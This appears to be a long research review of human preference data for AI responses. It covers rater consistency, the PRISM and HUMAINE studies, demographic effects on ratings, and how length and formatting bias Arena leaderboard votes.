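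Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how much each rater's scores varied across prompts on one theme, relative to how much they varied across random sets of prompts the same person scored. Raters with less variation scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the more variable raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers take this as evidence that inconsistent raters are more permissive. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a rater who distinguishes carefully between them may look inconsistent by this measure.

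### Repeated judgments of AI responses

Only two published studies appear to have tested whether people repeat their preferences between AI responses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a three-day retest, and PRISM-X, a later trial with returning PRISM participants, reports a self-consistency figure. In the three-day retest, ten participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. The researchers had picked pairs in which this information substantially changed the answer.

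They repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences (34 of 46) and 58.6% of their slight ones (17 of 29). Stronger preferences should be more consistent, but with so few comparisons the gap could be due to chance. People also reversed themselves less often than these figures suggest, because a change from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as inconsistent too.

If people repeat 73.9% of their strong preferences, a perfect model of each person would predict between 74% and 85% of them. It would predict 74% if some choices are certain and the rest are coin flips, and 85% if all are equally uncertain. The paper's reward model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences among people whose choices it had not seen in training. A perfect model would therefore do one to twelve points better, though this range doesn't account for the uncertainty from the tiny retest sample.

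Each participant judged answers to their own queries, so no two rated the same pair, and the data cannot separate the shared component from the personal one. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had several people rate the same pairs of AI responses and repeat some of them after a long delay, but they judged how similar the responses were, not which was better. No repeated score moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. People can evidently judge AI responses consistently when the question depends less on taste.

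The research mainly lacks a study in which many people choose between the same AI responses twice. Collecting this data would add little to a project's cost. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

### What repeated survey answers show

A retest of survey answers gives some idea of what such a study could reveal. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tested whether language models can predict how particular people will answer questions. It used Twin-2K-500, a survey in which 2,058 people answered more than 500 questions on topics such as personality and economic preferences. The participants answered 88 of the questions twice, typically about four weeks apart.

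Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average answer, which corresponds to the shared component, from responses to 49 survey items and divided up the remaining variance. A general tendency to answer high or low, equivalent to leniency, accounted for 6.4%, stable differences on particular questions for 54.8%, and inconsistency for 38.8%. Without leniency, stable differences make up 59% of the variance and inconsistency 41%. Removing the shared component from the worked example would leave a similar split, 55% to 45%.

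Given a description of each person, a language model explained only 5.28% of the variance in how people departed from the average. The second round of answers showed that 61.2% of that variance was stable, so the model missed most of what it could in principle have predicted. Having people rate the same AI responses twice would similarly show how much of a personalized reward model's error is due to inconsistent ratings.

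Stable differences can still be hard to predict. People's earlier answers to the same questions captured 58% of their stable, question-specific differences, while the language model captured about 10%. Its success depended heavily on the subject. On ten questions about support for policies, it captured 13.4 of the 55.7 percentage points of variance that were stable and question-specific, but on 29 other questions it captured 0.4 of 49.7. If preferences over AI responses are similar, knowing that a user likes short answers to coding questions may not help much in predicting which poem they would choose.

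The participants' records contained some useful information that the language model did not use. A simple regression that learned from other people's answers to the same questions explained 15.35% of the variance, about three times as much as the language model. For a personalized assistant, the equivalent would be learning from other users who had judged the same responses.

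## The PRISM dataset of 1,500 people in 75 countries

PRISM links people's ratings of AI responses to a detailed record of who they are and what they say they want from AI. Participants largely agreed that AI should be accurate and helpful, but often gave very different scores to the same answer. Almost every prompt had only one rater, so the data can't directly show how much of this difference is personal taste.

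### How the study worked

Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers in November and December 2023 through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. The US and UK samples had about 300 people each and roughly matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity. The other participants came from 33 smaller country studies, with quotas that kept the number of people from each world region similar. Participants were born in 75 countries but lived in only 38.

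Each participant first completed a survey about their background, their values, the traits they considered important in an AI model, and the instructions they would give one. Kirk and colleagues report that 1,396 of them then talked with AI models. The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to the participant, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Of the 8,011 conversations, 61% were about values or controversies, so PRISM probably contains more disagreement than everyday chatbot use.

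The participant wrote the opening prompt, and up to four models, picked at random from 21, answered it. The participant then scored each answer on the hidden 1–100 scale, without guidelines on what makes an answer good. The conversation continued with the top-scoring model for at least one more turn.

The choice of responses affects how much people can disagree. The 21 models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, but also much weaker ones. When one participant asked whether any religions accept killing in some circumstances, two models replied with just a question mark, and the participant gave both a score of 1. Hardly anyone would like that answer, so including weak models makes people appear to agree more than they would about responses from today's better models. The researchers also told every model to answer in about 50 words, partly to stop length from influencing the scores. Zhang and colleagues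 found that length was the most common cause of disagreement in other datasets, so PRISM largely leaves out an important source of disagreement.

### What participants said they wanted

In the survey, participants rated how much they agreed that each of eight traits is important in an AI model, using a slider from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree).

| Trait | Mean | Standard deviation | Share of the largest possible standard deviation |
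|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.4 | 14.4 | 47% |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | 16.2 | 51% |
| Well written and coherent | 86.7 | 16.3 | 48% |
| Safe | 80.2 | 25.2 | 63% |
| Summarizes multiple viewpoints | 75.7 | 20.0 | 47% |
| Creative and inspiring | 69.6 | 22.1 | 48% |
| Learns from conversations and feels personalized | 67.9 | 24.6 | 53% |
| Reflects the participant's values or culture | 54.3 | 26.3 | 53% |

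People largely agreed that AI should be helpful and factual and should write well. They differed much more on whether it should reflect their own values or culture. Answers to that question had a standard deviation of 26, close to the 29 they would have if spread evenly over the whole scale.

Some of this contrast comes from the scale. When the mean is 89, most answers have to be near the top, so the standard deviation can't exceed about 31, whereas it can reach 50 when the mean is 54. The last column adjusts for this by dividing each standard deviation by the highest value possible for that mean. On this measure, people differed about as much over factuality as over shared values. They differed most over safety, because a minority cared much less about it than the high average suggests.

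The question about values also doesn't measure how much the answers people want differ. Two people may want opposite answers about abortion even though both gave a score of 100, and people who gave a 0 may all be happy with the same neutral answer. In a comment box, one participant wanted AI to "reflect Western cultural norms" and another wanted it to be sensitive to indigenous views.

Participants wrote instructions for an AI in their own words, without a list of values to choose from. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted all 1,500 answers by the values they expressed. Truthfulness came up in 49% of answers, and no other request came up in more than a quarter. Friendliness or helpfulness came up in 23%, usefulness in 22%, politeness in 22% and protection from harm in 21%. These percentages are approximate, because a second person who classified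 a tenth of the answers agreed only moderately with the original classifications (a kappa of 0.49).

People can want something and still leave it out of a 40-word answer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale acknowledge this, but they take the low percentages as a sign that different people want different things. The same participants rated the importance of factuality at 88.7 out of 100 on average. Even if everyone who mentioned truthfulness rated it 100, the others must have averaged about 78, so most of them evidently wanted it too.

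The meanings people gave to truth are better evidence of disagreement. Most people asked only for facts or accuracy. Among those who said more, some wanted AI to present all sides and let them decide, others wanted it to rely on reputable sources or expert consensus, and some wanted unpopular truths even if they offended people. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't report how many held each view. These demands all lead to the same answer about the capital of France, but they may lead to different answers about vaccines. One participant asked whether COVID vaccines are safe and considered the accurate answers propaganda.

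People who want accuracy may also fail to recognize it. In a sample of 50 conversations, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found 12 responses that made factual claims, and nine of these had at least one error. In two cases, the participant chose the response with the most mistakes.

Participants disagreed about some AI traits. Of the 229 who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Of the 162 who mentioned guardrails on what AI may say, 65% wanted them and 23% objected. Of all participants, 18% opposed AI that is biased or tries to influence people, but some complained of a Eurocentric bias and others of a liberal one.

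A default that users can change would resolve some of these conflicts. One participant wrote that AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". Under this rule, each user could decide without the AI having to predict their tastes.

People's stated preferences may not predict their choices. After each conversation, participants rated how much traits such as safety and creativity had influenced their choice of model. These ratings correlated only weakly with the preferences they had stated in the survey. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may struggle to state their preferences in the abstract, or that every response may have lacked the trait they wanted. The topic also matters, since a conversation about recipes gives people little reason to think about safety.

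### What participants chose to discuss

Participants wrote their own prompts, so their scores may differ just because they asked about different things. Kirk and colleagues used software to sort about 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics, then tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted each topic. Eleven percent of these relationships were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary participants asked about gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did. People over 55 asked about elections and travel more than those under 25, and US participants asked about abortion more than people from almost every other region.

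Groups also differed in their written instructions. In an exploratory analysis, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that men were about 13 percentage points less likely than other participants to ask for a friendly or helpful AI. People with graduate degrees were 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness.

Group membership is still a weak predictor of what any one person will discuss. Together with the type of conversation, it explained only 3% of the variance in topic choice on average. But low figures are normal for rare outcomes. If half the participants picked a topic 4% of the time and the other half 2%, group membership would explain just 0.3% of the variance, although one group was twice as likely to raise the topic. Differences in topic can therefore distort comparisons between groups. Kirk and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 has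 little knowledge of the subject. Men would then seem to dislike GPT-4, even if they judged its answers exactly as women did.

### Why the best model won only 45% of the time

Kirk and colleagues also calculated how often participants gave each model the top score when they saw it in the opening turn, averaged over participants. In the US sample, the best model received the top score 45% of the time. They conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone.

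A random choice among four responses would pick each one 25% of the time. Some models failed to respond, so participants saw about 3.75 responses on average, and the chance level was closer to 27%. The best model clearly beat that, but the result doesn't mean that the other 55% of people would have preferred a different model.

Everyone may have the same tastes but choose inconsistently. In a version of the Bradley–Terry formula for four options, a model whose answers score 0.9 points above three equal rivals wins 45% of the time. It beats any one rival 71% of the time, and the top model in the full dataset also won 71% of its pairwise comparisons on average. If everyone does have the same tastes, nobody would gain from having a model chosen for them personally.

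The same numbers could also come from stable differences in taste, with 45% of people always preferring the best model's answers and 55% always preferring another's. Or people might agree completely about which answer is best, and that model might write the best answer to 45% of prompts. Some of the variation almost certainly comes from the responses, because most conversations covered a new subject and the models' wording varied at random.

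PRISM has too few ratings per person to separate these possibilities. Participants who saw a given model saw it in about one and a half conversations on average, too few to establish a lasting preference for it. Kirk and colleagues point out that the best model would win even less often against all 20 others at once, but its share would also fall, to 11%, in the example where everyone has the same tastes. Which model ranks first also depends on the participants and topics included.

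Kirk and colleagues tested how well seven simple features of a response, including length, lists and refusals, explained the scores of 30,049 opening responses. Refusals scored about 9 points lower than otherwise similar responses, but all seven features together explained only 5.6% of the variance. The rest isn't all personal taste, because the analysis didn't account for whether an answer was correct or relevant, which people may largely agree on. It also didn't adjust for each participant's leniency or for the model that wrote the response.

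### Different scores for the same answer

When several people score the same response, the differences between their scores can't come from what the model wrote. PRISM wasn't designed to collect such scores, but some participants happened to ask the same question. Kirk and colleagues found 154 groups of almost identical prompts. The largest groups were greetings, but 14 participants, half of them religious and half not, asked "Does God exist?"

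In 40 cases, at least two participants scored identical responses to the same one of these prompts, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged 35 points. Three participants who asked whether God exists got the one-word answer "yes" and gave it 71, 17 and 17. Scores drawn at random from the whole scale would have produced an average gap of about 42, so these participants agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance. But many of the answers were greetings and introductions, which give people little to judge.

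Sometimes one participant received the same answer from two or more models. In 44 such cases, the participant's scores differed by 5.8 points on average, with a median of 1 point. The participants nearly always saw the identical answers side by side and scored them at the same time, so these small differences are weak evidence that people score consistently over time or that the 35-point gaps between people reflect lasting differences.

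The comparison therefore shows how precisely people can position a slider, which helps in deciding when two scores count as a tie. Kirk and colleagues suggest a margin of 5 to 10 points. The comparison doesn't show whether people would give the same score in another conversation, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that some people did not.

People's scores also differ because some people rate more leniently than others. Subtracting each person's average score would remove this difference, but Kirk and colleagues warn that this kind of adjustment could also remove real preferences. Someone who gives every answer a low score may be a harsh judge, or may come from a community that all 21 models serve badly.

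### One rater per prompt

PRISM contains 68,371 scores, but researchers can compare different people's judgments of the same response only in those 40 exact matches. Nearly all the other scores are for responses that only one person saw, so researchers can't separate that person's taste from whatever else affected the score.

Researchers can still estimate the personal component indirectly by training a model on some of a person's ratings and testing whether it predicts the rest better than a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings. PRISM suits this approach because it links each person's ratings to a detailed profile. Few other datasets do, which is why *PRISM-X* (2026) uses it to study personalized models. But PRISM has only about six conversations per person, so if the personal model predicts little better, participants may have few stable tastes of their own, or the model may have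 had too little data to learn them.

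## How much age, country and other group traits explain

People of different ages and countries prefer different AI responses on average, but these differences are small compared with those between members of the same group. Knowing a new user's age or country is therefore of limited help to a developer who wants to adapt an assistant before learning that user's tastes.

The main evidence on AI responses comes from HUMAINE, a project run by Prolific, which also supplied the participants for PRISM and MultiPref. Prolific sells AI developers access to human raters, so it benefits from results that make human ratings seem hard to replace. Its company report, *The State of HUMAINE*, covers 23,707 people in the UK and US, 51 AI models and 50,769 votes with a clear winner, collected up to June 2026. Prolific keeps the conversations private so that developers can't train on them.

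*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), a peer-reviewed paper on an earlier stage of the project, ranked 28 models and compared the rankings across groups. All three researchers work at Prolific. The paper supports some of the company's claims about age, but the results on predicting votes and on patterns of judgment come only from the company report.

### How HUMAINE works

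Each participant chooses a topic and sends the same messages to two anonymous models side by side. After at least three turns, the participant picks the better model or calls a tie, both overall and on four dimensions: task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust and safety. In the data that Petrova and colleagues analyzed, participants called a tie in 65% of judgments about trust and safety but only 10% of overall judgments.

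HUMAINE lets people choose their topics, which makes the conversations realistic but means that no two people judge the same responses. Its data can therefore show that one model usually beats another, but not whether a second person would have made the same choice in any given conversation. Without a measure of pairwise agreement, the data can't be used to test Prolific's claim that when people pick a winner, "they mostly agree which response was stronger".

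### The 66% limit on predicting votes

Researchers at Prolific tried to predict from the conversation alone which response each person would pick. They measured features such as length, structure, hedging and flattery, had a language model score the quality of the responses, and trained predictors on the results. The predictors were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did just as well on raters whose votes weren't in the training data. Predictors based on sentence embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, were right only 59% of the time.

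Other ways of predicting raters' choices barely helped. A language model that read both responses and predicted the winner changed accuracy by about a point, even with access to the rater's past reasoning. Sorting raters into hidden classes with different preferences made no difference. The researchers also had a language model explain choices it had already seen, and turned the explanations into features, such as whether a response commits to a recommendation. When they scored these features without revealing the winner, accuracy fell by 1.4 points, so the explanations had sounded convincing only because the model knew the outcome.

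Prolific acknowledges that the failed predictions could reflect either real preferences that its methods miss or inconsistency within each person. It also acknowledges that it hasn't yet run the retest needed to tell these apart. Measuring how often raters agree would also help, because the best pooled model is right at least as often as two raters agree. If raters agreed on 60% of these choices, the best pooled model would be right between 60% and 72% of the time, so the 66% that Prolific's predictors reached could be close to the limit. If they agreed on 77%, the best pooled model would be right at least 77% of the time, and Prolific's predictors would be at least 11 points below it.

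The 66% also depends on which models people compared. Petrova and colleagues used an algorithm that favored pairs of models whose winner was hardest to predict. If the later data came from the same algorithm, it contains more close contests than random pairing would, and close contests are harder to predict. According to Prolific, the measured gap in quality was more than twice as large when the winner was clear.

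Information about the rater did not improve Prolific's predictions, but this is only weak evidence that people share the same tastes. The project has only about two decisive votes per person, on different topics and often different models, which is little basis for predicting which answer that person would prefer next time.

Prolific thinks a second result supports the limit. It applied factor analysis, which looks for common causes behind several measurements, to each participant's five ratings. A single factor explained 65% of the variance, which suggests that people mostly record one overall impression. Prolific argues that this share is a natural ceiling on accuracy and that its closeness to 66% is probably not a coincidence.

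But the 65% measures how closely one person's five ratings match one another, while the 66% measures how often a model predicts the winner. If participants picked a winner by tossing a coin and gave that answer to all five questions, one factor would explain 100% of the variance, but nobody could predict the votes better than chance. For two equally likely outcomes, 66% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32 between predictions and votes, or about 10% of the variance, which is far less than the 65%.

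### How people reach their decisions

Having failed to predict who would win, Prolific looked at how each person's four specific ratings related to their overall choice. It sorted 48,864 decisive votes into three families:

| Pattern | Share of votes | How the specific ratings relate to the overall choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 42% | They all favor the overall winner, with at most one tie |
| Focus | 41% | Some favor the overall winner and the rest are ties |
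| Flip | 17% | At least one favors the losing model |

A flip occurs, for example, when someone finds one model more trustworthy but chooses the other overall. Participants were slightly less inclined to use the winner again after a flip (4.27 out of 5) than after a sweep (4.52).

Individual raters tend to repeat the same pattern. Among the 9,681 raters with at least two comparisons, repeats were on average 2.7 times as common as chance would predict. This figure must refer to narrower patterns than the three families, because 2.7 times the 42% share of sweeps would be more than 100%. Prolific also describes a finer set of about 15 patterns. If those were equally common, a rater would repeat a pattern about 18% of the time, compared with 7% by chance. Most votes would still follow a different pattern from the rater's previous one.

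These patterns describe how people fill in the form, not which responses they like, so two people with opposite tastes can both be sweepers. The patterns resemble leniency more than the personal component, and a developer could not use them to decide which answer to give. They may help predict ties, though. When predicting whether a rater would pick a winner, using the rater's history raised the AUROC from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70.

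Prolific found almost no link between the three families and demographics. Cramér's V, which measures the association between two sets of categories from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was about 0.05. If half of all votes were sweeps, this could mean 52.5% sweeps in one group and 47.5% in another group of the same size. Individual votes are partly random, so demographics may be somewhat more strongly linked to how a person usually judges.

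According to Prolific, the patterns matter far more than demographics, because a model's share of wins against the same rival varies by 25 to 40 percentage points between patterns. This comparison is unfair because a rater's age is known before the vote, but the pattern comes from the vote itself. A model that writes well will win more of the votes decided by writing style. Prolific accepts that the patterns describe judgments and don't predict them, and it is now surveying participants' psychology to find traits that might predict them.

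### What the "about 1%" measures

In Prolific's study, demographic group predicts about 1% of the variation in how engaged raters are, measured by how much they write in optional comments. Prolific opens its report with the broader claim that demographics explain about 1% of how people judge. But the amount someone writes doesn't show which response they preferred, so the 1% figure can't show how well age or country predicts a vote.

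Prolific also found that the five ratings were related in nearly the same way in every demographic group. This suggests that people of different ages and countries understood the questions similarly. It doesn't show that they liked the same responses, because two groups could form their overall impressions in the same way and still prefer different models.

In their peer-reviewed paper, Petrova and colleagues compared groups' choices by extending the Bradley–Terry model to allow ties and to adjust each AI model's score for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Age mattered most. An AI model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those over 54.

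Older participants also called slightly more ties, 12.5% of overall judgments against 9.7% among the youngest. Combinations of traits had little clear additional effect. Among Americans, the tie rate for every combination was within two percentage points of what the separate traits predicted. In the UK, the largest gap was 8.5 points, but some combinations had few participants. With 26 observations, the smallest number reported, a tie rate typically varies by about six points by chance alone.

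In an earlier *Product Updates* entry, Prolific called age the largest source of disagreement, but in its 2026 report it said demographics barely affect what people prefer. Both statements can be roughly right, because a small difference between groups can change the ranking of models that are almost equally popular.

Suppose 55% of younger people always prefer short answers and 45% always prefer long ones, with the proportions reversed among older people. A model that writes short answers would beat one that writes long answers among younger people and lose to it among older people. Yet age would explain only 1% of the variance in choices, and someone who predicted choices from age would be right just 55% of the time. Because everyone in this example has a fixed taste, one earlier choice would predict all of a person's later ones.

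### Group effects in other kinds of ratings

HUMAINE doesn't report how much of the variation in votes comes from group traits. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) estimated the share for ratings in ten datasets, where people rated texts for qualities such as politeness and toxicity. The raters didn't compare AI responses, but several people rated each text. Hu and Collier used a regression to separate the effect of the text from the effect of raters' traits. All ten datasets recorded demographics, and some also recorded attitudes or behavior, such as media habits. The table shows six of the datasets.

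| What people rated | Explained by the text | Explained by raters' traits | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias in posts | 73% | 3% | 24% |
| Toxicity of tweets | 57% | 5% | 39% |
| Politeness of emails | 44% | 1% | 55% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 29% | 4% | 67% |
| Toxicity of posts from three sites | 24% | 11% | 65% |
| Irony in posts | 20% | 9% | 71% |

Hu and Collier say that raters' traits explain 1.4% to 10.6% of the variance in their ratings, although their own results include one dataset at 0.5%. When they applied a similar regression to votes in the 2012 US presidential election, demographics, attitudes and behavior together explained 72% of the variance. So the method can detect strong effects of people's traits where they exist, at least when the data include political attitudes as well as age and gender.

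The unexplained part includes personal taste, individual leniency and inconsistency, which these datasets can't separate. It also includes some group differences, because the regression only tests whether a group gives higher or lower ratings overall. It would miss, for example, older people finding one joke ruder and another milder than younger people do. The percentages for raters' traits may therefore understate what members of a group have in common.

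In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the US and Germany each rate five AI responses for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness. The responses came from a pool of 1,761, and about three people rated each one. All the prompts concerned gender, and the model that answered them had no safety training. For some responses, the researchers told it to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy. If groups differ in how they judge AI responses, the differences should show up in these ratings.

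Seven of the 70 group comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce three or four. The results are odds ratios, which compare two groups' odds of giving a higher rating. The abstract misdescribes them as percentage differences in ratings, such as men rating responses "18% less toxic" than women did. The last column of the table converts the odds ratios to percentages, assuming 40% of the reference group agree that a response has the quality being rated.

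| Group | Reference group | Quality rated | Odds ratio | Agreement, if 40% of the reference group agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxic | 0.82 | 35% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypically biased | 0.79 | 35% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 46% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 | 46% |
| Black participants | White participants | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 49% |
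| Black participants | White participants | Sensitive | 1.58 | 51% |
| Ages 51–60 | Ages 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 28% |

Some of these gaps are large enough to matter, but the age gap is hard to interpret because people over 60 rated helpfulness about the same as the youngest group did. Living in Germany rather than the US made no significant difference to any of the five ratings.

People within each group still disagreed a lot. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.38 among both women and men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the political and ethnic groups. If gender or politics were the main reason for disagreement, people who share those traits would agree far more.

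Their analysis, like Hu and Collier's, estimates how highly each group rates responses overall. If conservatives rate every response higher for emotional awareness than liberals do, the two groups may still rank the responses in the same order. The differences in the table could therefore come from some groups giving higher ratings to everything, which would not affect which of two responses they prefer.

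How strictly people rate responses can still affect a model trained on their ratings. Ali and colleagues trained seven language models on equal amounts of data from different groups and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants'. In each case the stricter group's ratings had the stronger effect, perhaps because those raters marked more responses as ones to avoid. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24 points, so the gaps between groups are modest compared with the effect of the training itself.

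### Why groups can be similar when individuals are not

The ecological fallacy is inferring what a person thinks from the average of their group. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues added components for each demographic group to a model that already predicted how individual raters label toxic content. The additions did not significantly improve its predictions.

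A larger study shows more directly that weak group effects can exist alongside strong personal ones. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) used 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people across five tasks, including judging the safety of conversations between people and AI. They trained a language model to predict each person's rating from the text alone, from the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus an arbitrary ID number for the rater. The ID number lets the model learn a person's habits from their other ratings.

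When the model predicted how raters it had already seen would judge new texts, demographics helped a little and the rater's ID helped much more. Adding demographics to the ID brought no clear further gain. For new raters, demographics barely improved its predictions.

Orlikowski and colleagues found that most of the gain from using demographics with familiar raters came from people with a unique combination of traits. If only one rater is a Black man aged 35 to 39 with a high school education, that description identifies him as surely as an ID number. Demographics brought no consistent improvement for people who shared their profile with many others, which suggests the model had mostly learned to recognize individuals rather than what their groups have in common.

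These raters judged about 40 to 50 texts each in four of the tasks, and 350 in the safety task. That may be why the model could learn their habits, which was not possible with Prolific's roughly two decisive votes per person. But some of what it learned was probably how lenient each rater was, because it predicted ratings on a scale, not choices between responses. If a rater calls most things offensive, a model that learns this will predict that rater's scores better, even if it learns nothing about their tastes.

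Leniency probably isn't the whole explanation. In the survey retest by Ahn and colleagues, stable differences on particular questions accounted for far more of the variance than a general tendency to answer high or low. If ratings of AI responses follow the same pattern, an assistant could not infer most of the differences between users from their age or country, and would have to learn them from each user's own choices.

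## Length, formatting and confidence in crowd votes

Longer, more heavily formatted and more confident responses often win votes. On the public leaderboard Arena, the longer of two responses has a clear advantage, while in HUMAINE it has none. Both results are averages over many voters, and the little evidence on individuals suggests that a sizable minority prefers lighter formatting.

### How Arena separates style from substance

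Visitors to Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, vote between responses from two anonymous models, and the site ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry formula. In 2024 the ranking put GPT-4o-mini, a small model, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which didn't match many people's experience of using them. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that then ran the site, tested whether presentation was part of the reason. Its method, style control, adds four terms to the formula:

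log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + c₁ × length + c₂ × lists + c₃ × headings + c₄ × bold text

Each feature is the difference between the two responses' values divided by the sum of those values. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore gives 0.02 for responses of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for responses of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS then put the features on a common scale, so that each coefficient gives the effect of a change of one standard deviation.

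The regression estimates the models' strengths and the style coefficients together. It can separate them because a model's answers are longer than its rival's on some prompts and shorter on others. If one model always wrote exactly twice as much as every rival, nobody could tell whether voters liked the model or the length.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
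| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Suppose two models are equally strong, but one gives a response that is one standard deviation longer. With a length coefficient of 0.25, the longer response wins 1 / (1 + e^−0.25), or 56%, of the time. A response that is two standard deviations longer wins 62% of the time. Using one standard deviation more lists raises the win rate by less than one percentage point.

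Formatting seems more important when the regression leaves out length. The three formatting coefficients add up to 0.211 without length and 0.074 with it, so about two thirds of the apparent effect comes from formatted responses being longer.

The adjustment moved some models a long way. The table shows their overall ranks in 2024.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
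|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

These changes look larger than they are, because many models had nearly equal scores. Five of them shared sixth place before the adjustment. The top model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first throughout.

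A style-controlled ranking may not accurately reflect substance. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that length may go along with quality. For example, when a model works through a hard problem step by step, its answer gets longer and is more likely to be right. The regression attributes some of that improvement to length, so the model's score ends up too low. A randomized trial that varied length while keeping the content the same would avoid this problem, and LMSYS said it planned to run such trials.

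Arena still uses the method. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended it to emojis and to how positive or negative a response sounds, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* released the code that produces the style-controlled rankings. The style-controlled ranking was the default view for text in October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page that tracks the leaderboard. The leaderboard for models that search the web is an exception. Arena switched it to the plain Bradley–Terry formula in August 2025 because style affected those votes differently and needed more study, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

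In May 2026 Arena added terms for two other biases, which it had found in votes collected by interrupting ordinary chats. Voters favored the response on the left, and they favored models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Without the extra term, favoring the left-hand response would be counted as a preference about the responses themselves.

### Features that win in one dataset and lose in another

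LMSYS chose its four features in advance. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead used software to find the features that distinguish responses. The study covered seven datasets, including Arena, PRISM, Anthropic's early data, Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, and Community Alignment, in which people compared responses that one model had written to reflect diverse values. The researchers removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math questions, because correctness might decide those votes.

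For each pair, the researchers subtracted one response's embedding (its meaning as a list of numbers) from the other's. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe each difference using about four features from a fixed set of 32. They had a language model read five pairs in which a feature was strong and describe that feature in words, such as "uses emojis". To check the description, they had a second language model use it to label 300 new pairs, and they kept the feature only if those labels matched its values. Finally, they estimated how each feature affected the chance of winning, after adjusting for the difference in word count.

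The features account for much of what a reward model can predict. Their average AUROC was 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same votes and 0.5 for guessing. They also resemble the reasons people give. In Community Alignment, some raters explained their choices, and 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one feature active in that pair of responses, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

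Several features had opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in Anthropic's data. An informal tone helped on Arena, but in PRISM it hurt responses more than any other feature. Reddit users favored comments that took a critical stance, while Community Alignment's raters marked such responses down. A reward model trained on a mixture of these datasets therefore gets conflicting training signals about these features.

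The reversals could reflect differences in the prompts and responses rather than in people's tastes. The same person might welcome a joke under a Reddit post but find it irritating in reply to a question about religion. Telling these explanations apart would require Reddit users and PRISM participants to judge the same responses.

The preferences a dataset can reveal also depend on which responses people compare. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models, so they differed mainly in tone, style and whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's came from one model told to write four answers with diverse values, so they had a fairly uniform style but differed in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options.

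People may vote against responses with a certain feature without objecting to the feature itself. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized sustainability did much worse than others, although 75% of the raters placed themselves at the political center or on the left. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability was off topic. One person had asked for elegant outfits for a formal event and was advised to rent or buy second-hand for environmental reasons. A reward model trained on such votes could learn to penalize mentions of the environment even when a user asks about it.

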